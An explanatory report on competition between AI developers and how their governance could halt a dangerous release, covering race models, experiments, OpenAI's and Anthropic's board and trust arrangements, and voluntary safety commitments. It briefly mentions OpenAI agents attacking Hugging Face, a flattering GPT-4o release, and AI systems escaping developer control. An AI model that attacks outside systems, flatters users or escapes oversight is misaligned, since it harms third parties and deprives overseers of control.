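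Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because every team then behaves as if it were average. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team can see all the capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, its score is 0.6, which the runner-up can match only by taking no precautions. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of success. So a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 would allow 0.5.

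In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different model and reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

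They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms would on average be better off if nobody built AGI, yet they keep racing. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) applies related reasoning to the United States and China. Under standard investment theory, an investor facing extreme uncertainty should wait, but the fear that a rival will move first can outweigh the value of waiting.

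The critical number of firms matters for policy on computing power, the resource that governments can most easily restrict. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but when there are few firms, extra resources can also make it safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend mergers. Neither recommendation is conclusive, because these models mostly leave out the higher prices and concentrated power that the public would face in a market with one or two developers.

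### What changes the outcome of a race

Competition can cancel the safety benefit of better safety techniques. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled this effect in 2022, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model. Suppose a company can sell an AI system with a performance score of 100 at a 2% risk of disaster, and then a new technique halves the risk. The company could keep the score at 100 and run a 1% risk, or raise the score to 120 and keep the risk at 2%. If it doesn't raise the score, its rival may. If both move to 120, customers get a better product, but the public is no safer than before.

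People also take more risks when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit, while competition can cancel all of it. The exception is a company that already runs its systems so close to the limit of performance that going further is too expensive. It can't turn extra safety into speed, so the technique reduces risk. Small safety advances may therefore help most where companies were careless to begin with. Total risk can even rise in the model, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation consider highly unlikely to hold in practice.

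Regulation can stop companies from giving up safety for speed, although it doesn't help in every race. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled developers who work through a series of steps towards a large final prize. Careless developers go faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

If every developer is careless, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. If the probability of a setback is *p*, carelessness is better for the group when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) > 1, or when *p* is below about 0.33.

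The calculation is different for an individual developer. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful opponent and half of it against a careless one, or three quarters on average if both kinds are equally likely. A careful developer wins half against a careful opponent and nothing against a careless one, or a quarter on average. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if 1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.25, so *p* must be above about 0.78.

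When the risk of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.78, the developers would all be better off if they were all careful, but they race anyway, so a rule that forces them to be careful helps them. Above 0.78 the rule makes no difference, because fear of a setback is enough to make them careful. Below 0.33 the rule only delays the benefits. These thresholds apply when the prize is close and much larger than what developers earn along the way. If the prize is far off, the steady income matters more and careful developers can do well without a rule, and in some cases Han and colleagues would even encourage more risk-taking.

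The 0.33 threshold is too generous to the companies because Han and colleagues count only the companies' own gains and losses, including setbacks that hit all of them at once. If a setback also meant an attack on hospitals and power grids, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't generally race each other to sell untested medicine. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They argue that these forces are weaker in AI, which leaves developers with a collective action problem in which all would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners.

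Developers can sometimes solve a collective action problem over safety themselves. For example, two developers could agree to test every new model for three months. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make such an agreement more likely to last: the developers trust each other, both gain a lot if both test, a developer that tests while the other cheats loses little, the one that cheats gains little, and both lose badly if neither tests. Outsiders can improve several of these conditions, for example by inspecting both companies or by rewarding those that meet a standard. The developers could still compete over everything else. A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but the law is right to leave it alone because customers benefit.

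Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is worth as much as competing companies believe. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and studies of other industries have found that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. If AI is similar, developers will have less reason to cut corners on safety.

### How people behave in a simulated race

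In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a race model into an online game and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

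The researchers found no significant difference in how careful people were when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, though they had predicted more care at 90%. People's general taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen the safe option, the odds of switching were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round. There is weaker evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives people to take risks. The effect of race position barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another.

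Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Everyone in the game also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. It does suggest that warning racers of danger may change their behaviour less than seeing a competitor slow down.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests seven AI models as players in the same kind of race, in groups of two to five. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and the models behaved very differently from one another. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoff of a choice. These results are weak evidence about companies and a reason to distrust simulations that use chatbots in place of executives.

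### Whether companies behave like the models

In the week that Anthropic's shares began trading, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the rivalry between AI developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He said this was bad and that the moment called for more caution.

Uncertainty about rivals' precautions is more worrying than uncertainty about their capabilities, because a company that cannot see whether its competitors are testing properly may well assume that they aren't. In Armstrong's model, not knowing rivals' capabilities often makes the race safer. In the online game, where players could see each other's moves, a player was more likely to return to safe development after a rival made a safe choice.

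Shortened testing is the most direct sign that competition makes companies less careful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, under pressure to keep its competitive edge, had cut the time staff and outside groups had to test new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of those testing o3, a later model, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

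The reply is partly reasonable, because a fast automated test can find more than a slow manual one. But the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the same month, had done well in automated tests. Automated tests find the faults that somebody thought to test for, and people need time to notice the others. The report doesn't prove that competition was the only cause, but a company with no rivals would have had much less reason to hurry.

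Some companies have also accounted for competition in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time, since rewritten, had a similar provision in a footnote. It said that the company might lower its safeguards in such a case because it would add little to the total risk, and that it would then press the US government to regulate.

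There is a sensible argument for such clauses when the risk is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, another company that refuses protects few people and loses customers. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If each of two careless systems has its own 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the second nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

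The clauses also carry a risk that the online game illustrates. If two companies each reserve the right to match the other's lower standard, a lapse by one can lower the standards of both, and each company judges for itself whether the other has lapsed. The clauses would be safer if they required an outside body to confirm a lapse.

The best counterevidence comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with added safeguards against some dangerous uses in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A pure race model with close rivals would not predict that a company would withhold its most valuable new product from most customers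 for two months.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the delay was possible because Anthropic's founders and the trust that oversees the company agreed, but that it came "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". This matches Armstrong's model, in which a leader can be as cautious as its lead allows when everyone's capability is public. The restriction shows that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety when it is ahead, but not what it would do with a dangerous model if a rival had already released something similar.

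### Whether careful companies should compete at the frontier

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company at the frontier would make the whole industry more careful. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and a company with a good reputation attracts staff whom its rivals also want. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that although a leading company has more influence on the others, its lead "also accelerates the field".

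Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks this admission counts heavily against the strategy. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence to raise standards, Anthropic encourages others to race as well. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in the rest of the industry matching them. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place.

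The models don't settle this argument, because most of them assume that all the teams are alike. An extra team usually adds to the danger, but Anthropic would say that it is more careful than the average team and that others would have taken its place. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) comes closer by examining subsidies for safety-conscious developers, which don't reliably make a race safer unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. A company that is only slightly more careful than its rivals may therefore do more harm by speeding them up than good by setting an example.

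The events of September 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Two developments had helped convince him: AI was advancing much faster as it helped to build its successors, a trend that the evaluation group METR later measured at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

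Within days, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators, Isobel Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026). OpenAI's promise is the kind of imitation that the Race to the Top predicts. But admitting evaluators costs a company far less than delaying a model, and neither rival offered to slow down on its own.

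Anthropic didn't offer that either. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the company committed only to the evaluators, while every step that would slow development depended on somebody else. Amodei's plan for common limits also needs the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the dangers of AI systems acting on their own, and that legislation was the only solution.

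Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about what one company can do. In their model, if a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But rivals have little reason to slow down for a promise they cannot check, such as Amodei's promise, when Anthropic's shares began trading, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Evaluators who can see a company's work and publish what they find, even when it is unfavourable, would let rivals check such promises.

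## Who inside a company can stop a release

Outside evaluators can find a fault in a new model and publish it, but they cannot hold the model back. Somebody inside the company has to do that, often over the objections of colleagues who have already promised the model to customers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors judge a company's safety commitments by whether they would survive such a moment. His test comes down to three questions:

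- Who has the authority to pause a release, and can anyone override the pause?
- Who pays for the delay?
- What happens to someone who bypasses the rule?

A safety officer's written right to stop a launch offers little protection if a missed sales target would leave the company short of cash, or if the chief executive can launch anyway and justify it afterward.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 gives an idea of how much revenue a company could lose by stopping a release. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's reading of the company's prospectus. For the third quarter, Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report of roughly $17 billion, a rise of about 47%. If the company had found a danger in July that it couldn't fix quickly, and had held back every new product until October, keeping revenue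 flat, it would have forgone about $5.4 billion in that quarter. Delaying a single model would probably cost less, because customers would keep buying the older ones, but it could cost more in the long run if some of them moved to a rival.

Anthropic could have survived the delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so the lost revenue would have come to about 4% of the company's reserves. But Anthropic would still have had bills to pay, because it has agreed to spend $111 billion on computing from Google and $110 billion on computing from Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its operating profit in the second quarter was $1 billion, less than a fifth of what the delay would have cost. Sharma recommends that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves any launch, so that directors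 know whether using the safeguard would cause a crisis.

Working out who could have ordered the delay takes longer, and it starts with the company's legal form.

### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, created in 2013. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer, states that directors of an ordinary company must act in the company's best interests, while directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial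 general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

A duty to balance leaves directors wide freedom. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges don't second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. If Anthropic's board weighed the $5.4 billion against the danger, a shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose, whether the board had chosen to release or to wait. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that some scholars consider the public benefit corporation nearly redundant, because the same rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who take outsiders into account.

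Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the balance. They need 2% of the stock or stock worth $2 million, and several can combine their holdings to qualify. Before Anthropic's shares went on sale, IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* put the low end of the company's likely value at $1.5 trillion. At that value, $2 million is little more than a millionth of the stock, so a great many investors could sue. The people the duty is meant to protect can't sue unless they also own shares. A PBC must report on its progress towards its mission at least every two years, but no law requires an independent check of the report.

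Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) may matter most when somebody wants to buy the company. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cited Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example of conflict between profit and the public good. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell control must generally seek the best price reasonably available, whatever the buyer plans to do. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a PBC has no such obligation. Its directors could therefore refuse the highest bidder if that bidder meant to close the safety team.

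### How OpenAI's board lost a fight it had the power to win

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It had no shareholders, so its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, and generally only the directors and the state attorney general could sue over a breach. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so that year it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board still controlled the whole organization. OpenAI advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

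OpenAI's board formally had complete authority. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Five days later he was back, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists, and from OpenAI's own staff. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft. Many of them owned a stake in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal looked likely to destroy much of that value.

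The board had the authority to act but could not use it in practice, because it risked losing the company's researchers or its main investor, and an AI company is worth very little without either. The consequences fell on the directors who tried to discipline the chief executive.

The episode is only an indirect test of a safety veto, because the directors were not stopping a release. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in 2024 that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. The directors also explained themselves badly. A board that could point to a failed test and a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on its side.

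In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arm with a PBC that issues ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of them and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose offices supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

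- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore the shareholders' interests.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can order the company to reduce a danger. It can even halt a release that the company's own rules would allow.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
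- The company must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

These conditions go well beyond PBC law. Directors of an ordinary PBC may take $5.4 billion into account when deciding about a dangerous model, but OpenAI's directors may not. Public officials can also enforce the conditions without owning stock. The weak point is the overlap between the two boards, which at first had almost the same members. A Foundation director who votes to halt a release may have approved it the day before as a member of the company's board.

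Musk, an early donor, had sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that its partnership with Microsoft betrayed its nonprofit mission. His suit did not undo the new structure, and the charter's rule on safety decisions was still in place when CNA described it in September 2026. That week OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model because of security concerns. The decision shows that the company can stop itself, but it is harder for a committee to stop managers who want to go ahead.

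Investors may strain the conditions more than Musk did. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the structure make it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. The sale had not happened by late October, when Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expected it the following year.

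### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, designed a different check. In 2023 the company created a special Class T stock and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The stock earns nothing, but it lets the trustees elect and remove directors, and the number they could elect grew over time and as the company raised money. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and since then the trustees have elected one another to one-year terms.

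The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can only choose directors, who might then do so. After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he said it could not.

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust, but one of those four was empty. With three directors on each side, the trust's appointees no longer had a majority, and the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

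Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic gave seven of its co-founders a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Legal 500 traces the change through seven drafts of the prospectus. The first draft left control with the trust. A later one added a single Class F share, held by a company the seven own together, which carries 50.1% of those votes however many shares Anthropic sells.

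The founders needed the Class F share to keep control. Each held between 241 million and 246 million ordinary shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Split evenly among seven people, their holdings leave each with only a modest slice of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders tie, the share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's.

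According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the trust "generally" elects and removes the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board seats, and the founders' share decides the election of the others. News reports disagree about how firm the trust's majority is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the trust four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises the Associated Press, gives it only three outright. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Sharma also found that the proposed charter requires additional approval for one seat. The accounts are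 compatible if the trust has four seats and needs the committee's agreement to fill one of them.

The seventh seat could decide whether a model is released. Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the trustees want to wait. The three directors elected by the founders vote for release, and the trust's three vote for a delay. The seventh director, who holds the seat because both sides found him or her acceptable, casts the deciding vote. The trustees can decline to nominate anyone the founders would like, but then the seat stays empty, which under the charter that applied in October would have returned the decision to the chief executive.

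As chief executive, Amodei could most easily have ordered the $5.4 billion delay. Under Anthropic's safety policy, he and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether an assessment of a model's risks is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same danger. Apart from that case, a delay that Amodei opposed would have needed a majority of the board. The trustees could have pushed for a delay only by changing directors, and public shareholders cannot change the outcome of a vote even if they all agree.

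Sharma finds these safeguards substantive, but he asks who ensures that the required approvals come before a release, and how the company would settle a dispute between management, board and trust. He recommends that anyone who overrides a pause be required to record the reasons beforehand, and that the board decide in advance what happens to an executive who doesn't. In most companies, dismissal is the only penalty that would matter to a chief executive, and it can be hard to enforce. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was reinstated within days.

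### Who can end the trust and who can enforce it

Anthropic has called the trust an experiment and did not make it permanent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* found this suspicious because the trust is meant to act against people who stand to gain enormous sums, and the agreement, whose text was secret at the time, could have left it powerless even if nobody had intended that.

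The rule seems to have changed since. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. After the company filed its prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* found that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Employees vote on such matters through another new class of stock, Class E, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic most likely rewrote the rule when it created the new share classes for its IPO.

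If so, the trust is now safer from outside investors, who can't abolish it, but more vulnerable to the people it is supposed to watch. Four founders could try to abolish it, and the employees would decide whether they succeeded.

To sue to enforce the trust agreement, an outside investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. If those shares were worth $1 trillion in total, the investor or group would need to hold $100 billion of them, whereas $2 million of shares is enough to sue a public benefit corporation's directors. Nobody who first bought shares in the flotation could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement.

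*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* described the problem before the agreement became public. Investors might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they have no reason to sue trustees who allow the release of a dangerous product that makes money. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI are better placed in this respect because they gain nothing from a release.

The founders' share has no expiry date. It ends only if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, which starts a 450-day transition. When the transition ends, the company cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment, and the founders' vote no longer competes with the trust's choice of directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* predicts that this will happen well after the arrival of transformative AI, which the trust exists to keep safe.

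### Companies where founders hold the votes

The other large developers have no trust or foundation above them. Musk set up xAI as a PBC in 2023 and dropped that status the following year. Freedman notes in *Anthropic files for IPO* that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, and SpaceX's 2026 share sale concentrated power in Musk's hands. Nobody inside the company has a vote that could stop Musk from releasing an xAI model.

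Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes. DeepMind's own founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google has safety staff and review committees, but they work for the managers whose releases they might have to stop.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and his record shows the risk in Anthropic's arrangement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report, says that activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of child safety at Meta's annual meetings. The company resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. A founder whom nobody can outvote can ignore investors who want less harm as easily as those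 who want more profit.

In its defence, Anthropic describes its founders in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that their decisions may hurt the company's financial performance. Seven people also check one another better than one person checks themselves. But all seven have worked together for years, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that a decision is right than agreement among strangers.

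### Promises to share the profits

Some proposals reduce what anyone can gain by releasing a model too soon, without changing who has the power to release it. A windfall clause is a promise, which a company makes before it is rich, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in 2020. If a developer promised to donate half of any annual profit above $1 trillion, it would owe $100 billion in a year when it made a profit of $1.2 trillion. The promise costs little to make because such profits look unlikely at the time, but the company will be most tempted to escape it once it owes money.

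OpenAI's limit on investors' returns worked similarly, and the company dropped it in the 2025 restructuring. Someone who had invested $10 million at the highest multiple could have received at most $1 billion. The Foundation gave up its claim on everything above the limits in exchange for a fixed share of the company.

Whether that was a good bargain for the public depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the limits on all investors added up to $1 trillion and that the Foundation's new share is exactly a quarter:

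| Value of the company | Foundation's part under the limits | Foundation's part as a quarter-owner |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | $0 | $0.2 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The shares and the limits are worth the same to the Foundation at about $1.33 trillion. Below that, the Foundation is better off with the shares, which also give it money to spend much sooner. Above it, the limits would have been worth far more, and they were designed for that case. They also gave investors less reason to favour a dangerous release, since an investor who had reached the limit would gain nothing more from it.

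The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, 5% of the stock is worth $75 billion. These gifts are large, but they affect decisions less than a cap would. A founder who keeps a fifth of each extra dollar still gains from a higher share price, and so do the causes the founder supports. Someone convinced that the donations will save lives may find it harder to accept a delay that costs billions.

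### Whether a good structure survives pressure

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have explained why well-meaning companies tend to become ordinary ones, a process they call "amoral drift". Imagine a company whose shares trade at $100 and whose shareholders all care about safety. A bidder offers $110, planning to raise profits by abolishing the safety team. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't settle the outcome, so they have no reason to turn down the extra $10. Enough sell that the bidder wins. Directors who expect this abolish the safety team themselves to keep the share price high enough to deter a bid.

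Founder shares, trusts and nonprofit parents are good defences against investor pressure. A bidder can't buy Anthropic unless the founders agree, and the company's prospectus warned investors that profit might sometimes come second.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these defences guard against the wrong threat. It says the greatest danger to an AI company comes from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and business partners who hold a large claim on its future profits and whom it can't replace. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees prevailed without votes in 2023 because they could bring the company down by leaving. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, similarly concluded from the crisis that even inventive corporate structures struggle to contain the profit motive.

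Anthropic is open to the same pressure. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, but they also supply much of its computing, which gives them leverage that no charter can remove. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees include some of the most sought-after researchers in the world. Since the flotation, their shares have had a market price every trading day, so everybody can see what a cautious decision costs.

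Staff pressure doesn't always favour speed. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and moved to Anthropic. People who joined a company because of its mission may threaten to leave if it abandons that mission. Anthropic has tied employees' special votes to charitable pledges, which should give more say to those who care least about the share price. The design is sensible, but nobody has yet seen how those employees vote when billions of dollars are at stake.

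Critics also disagree about what a better structure would look like. An academic paper that Fortune described in June rated Anthropic's model above OpenAI's but argued that neither had resolved the conflict between mission and profit. Fortune singled out one difference, the investors' power to end the trust. A specialist in corporate governance may see this power as protection against trustees who answer to nobody and might wreck a sound company by mistake. Someone worried about catastrophe may see it as a way for the people with the most to gain to remove the last obstacle to a release. The choice depends partly on which mistake would do more harm. A needless delay costs $5.4 billion, much of which customers would spend a few months later anyway, but a release that should never have happened may be impossible to undo.

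The strongest evidence that either company's structure works would be a case where its trustees or safety committee delayed a release over management's objections. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview doesn't count, because the founders and the trust agreed on it.

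## Checking a company's promises against its conduct

Outsiders seldom learn how an argument over a release went inside a company, but they can compare what the company promised with what it does. Most of these promises are voluntary, and no law enforces them, so a company that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment.

Some promises are too vague to check. If a developer announces that it will "invest heavily in safety", it is hard to show later that it broke the promise, because it hasn't said how much counts as heavy. If it announces instead that a named laboratory will test by 1 March whether its next model can help people make nerve agents, and that it will not sell the model until the laboratory has published its results, anyone can find out on 2 March whether the laboratory ran the test.

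### Four questions to ask of a promise

An assessor can put the same four questions to any commitment:

1. Is it specific? Before looking at the company's conduct, the assessor should write down what would count as a breach. If nothing would, there is no point in going on.
2. Is it dated? A company can leave a promise without a deadline unfulfilled for ever and never break it.
3. Who verifies it? The company's own word is the weakest evidence. An outsider with access to the work, who may publish unfavourable findings, is much better.
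4. Did it hold when it became costly? A promise to test for three months proves little if the developer had nothing ready to sell in those months.

The hardest question to answer is whether a company keeps a promise when it conflicts with the company's interests. Many promises never face that conflict, and these should be recorded as untested rather than kept. Companies also rewrite promises, sometimes just before they would have constrained the company. An assessor therefore needs a copy of the wording from the day the company made the promise and another from the day the conflict arose.

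### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Nine more joined over the following year. They promised to have internal and external testers attack new models to find dangers, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to guard the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, to help the public recognise AI-generated content, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to study harms to society, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer.

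None of the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House had a deadline, and the White House appointed nobody to check them. The promise of a reward scheme for reporting flaws is easy to check because the scheme either exists or doesn't. The promise to work on cancer is much harder to check because hardly any conduct would breach it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments against a detailed rubric, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

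A score of zero can mean that a company leaves its model weights exposed, or that it doesn't disclose how it protects them. Companies have a decent reason for not disclosing this, since a detailed account would help attackers. But a company would reveal little by naming an outside firm that has inspected its security. The average score also covers very different businesses, because some of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, aren't frontier developers.

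A high score for disclosure doesn't show that a company kept its promises under pressure. OpenAI earned the highest score in the same year that, according to the Financial Times, it gave some outside testers less than a week to evaluate its o3 model.

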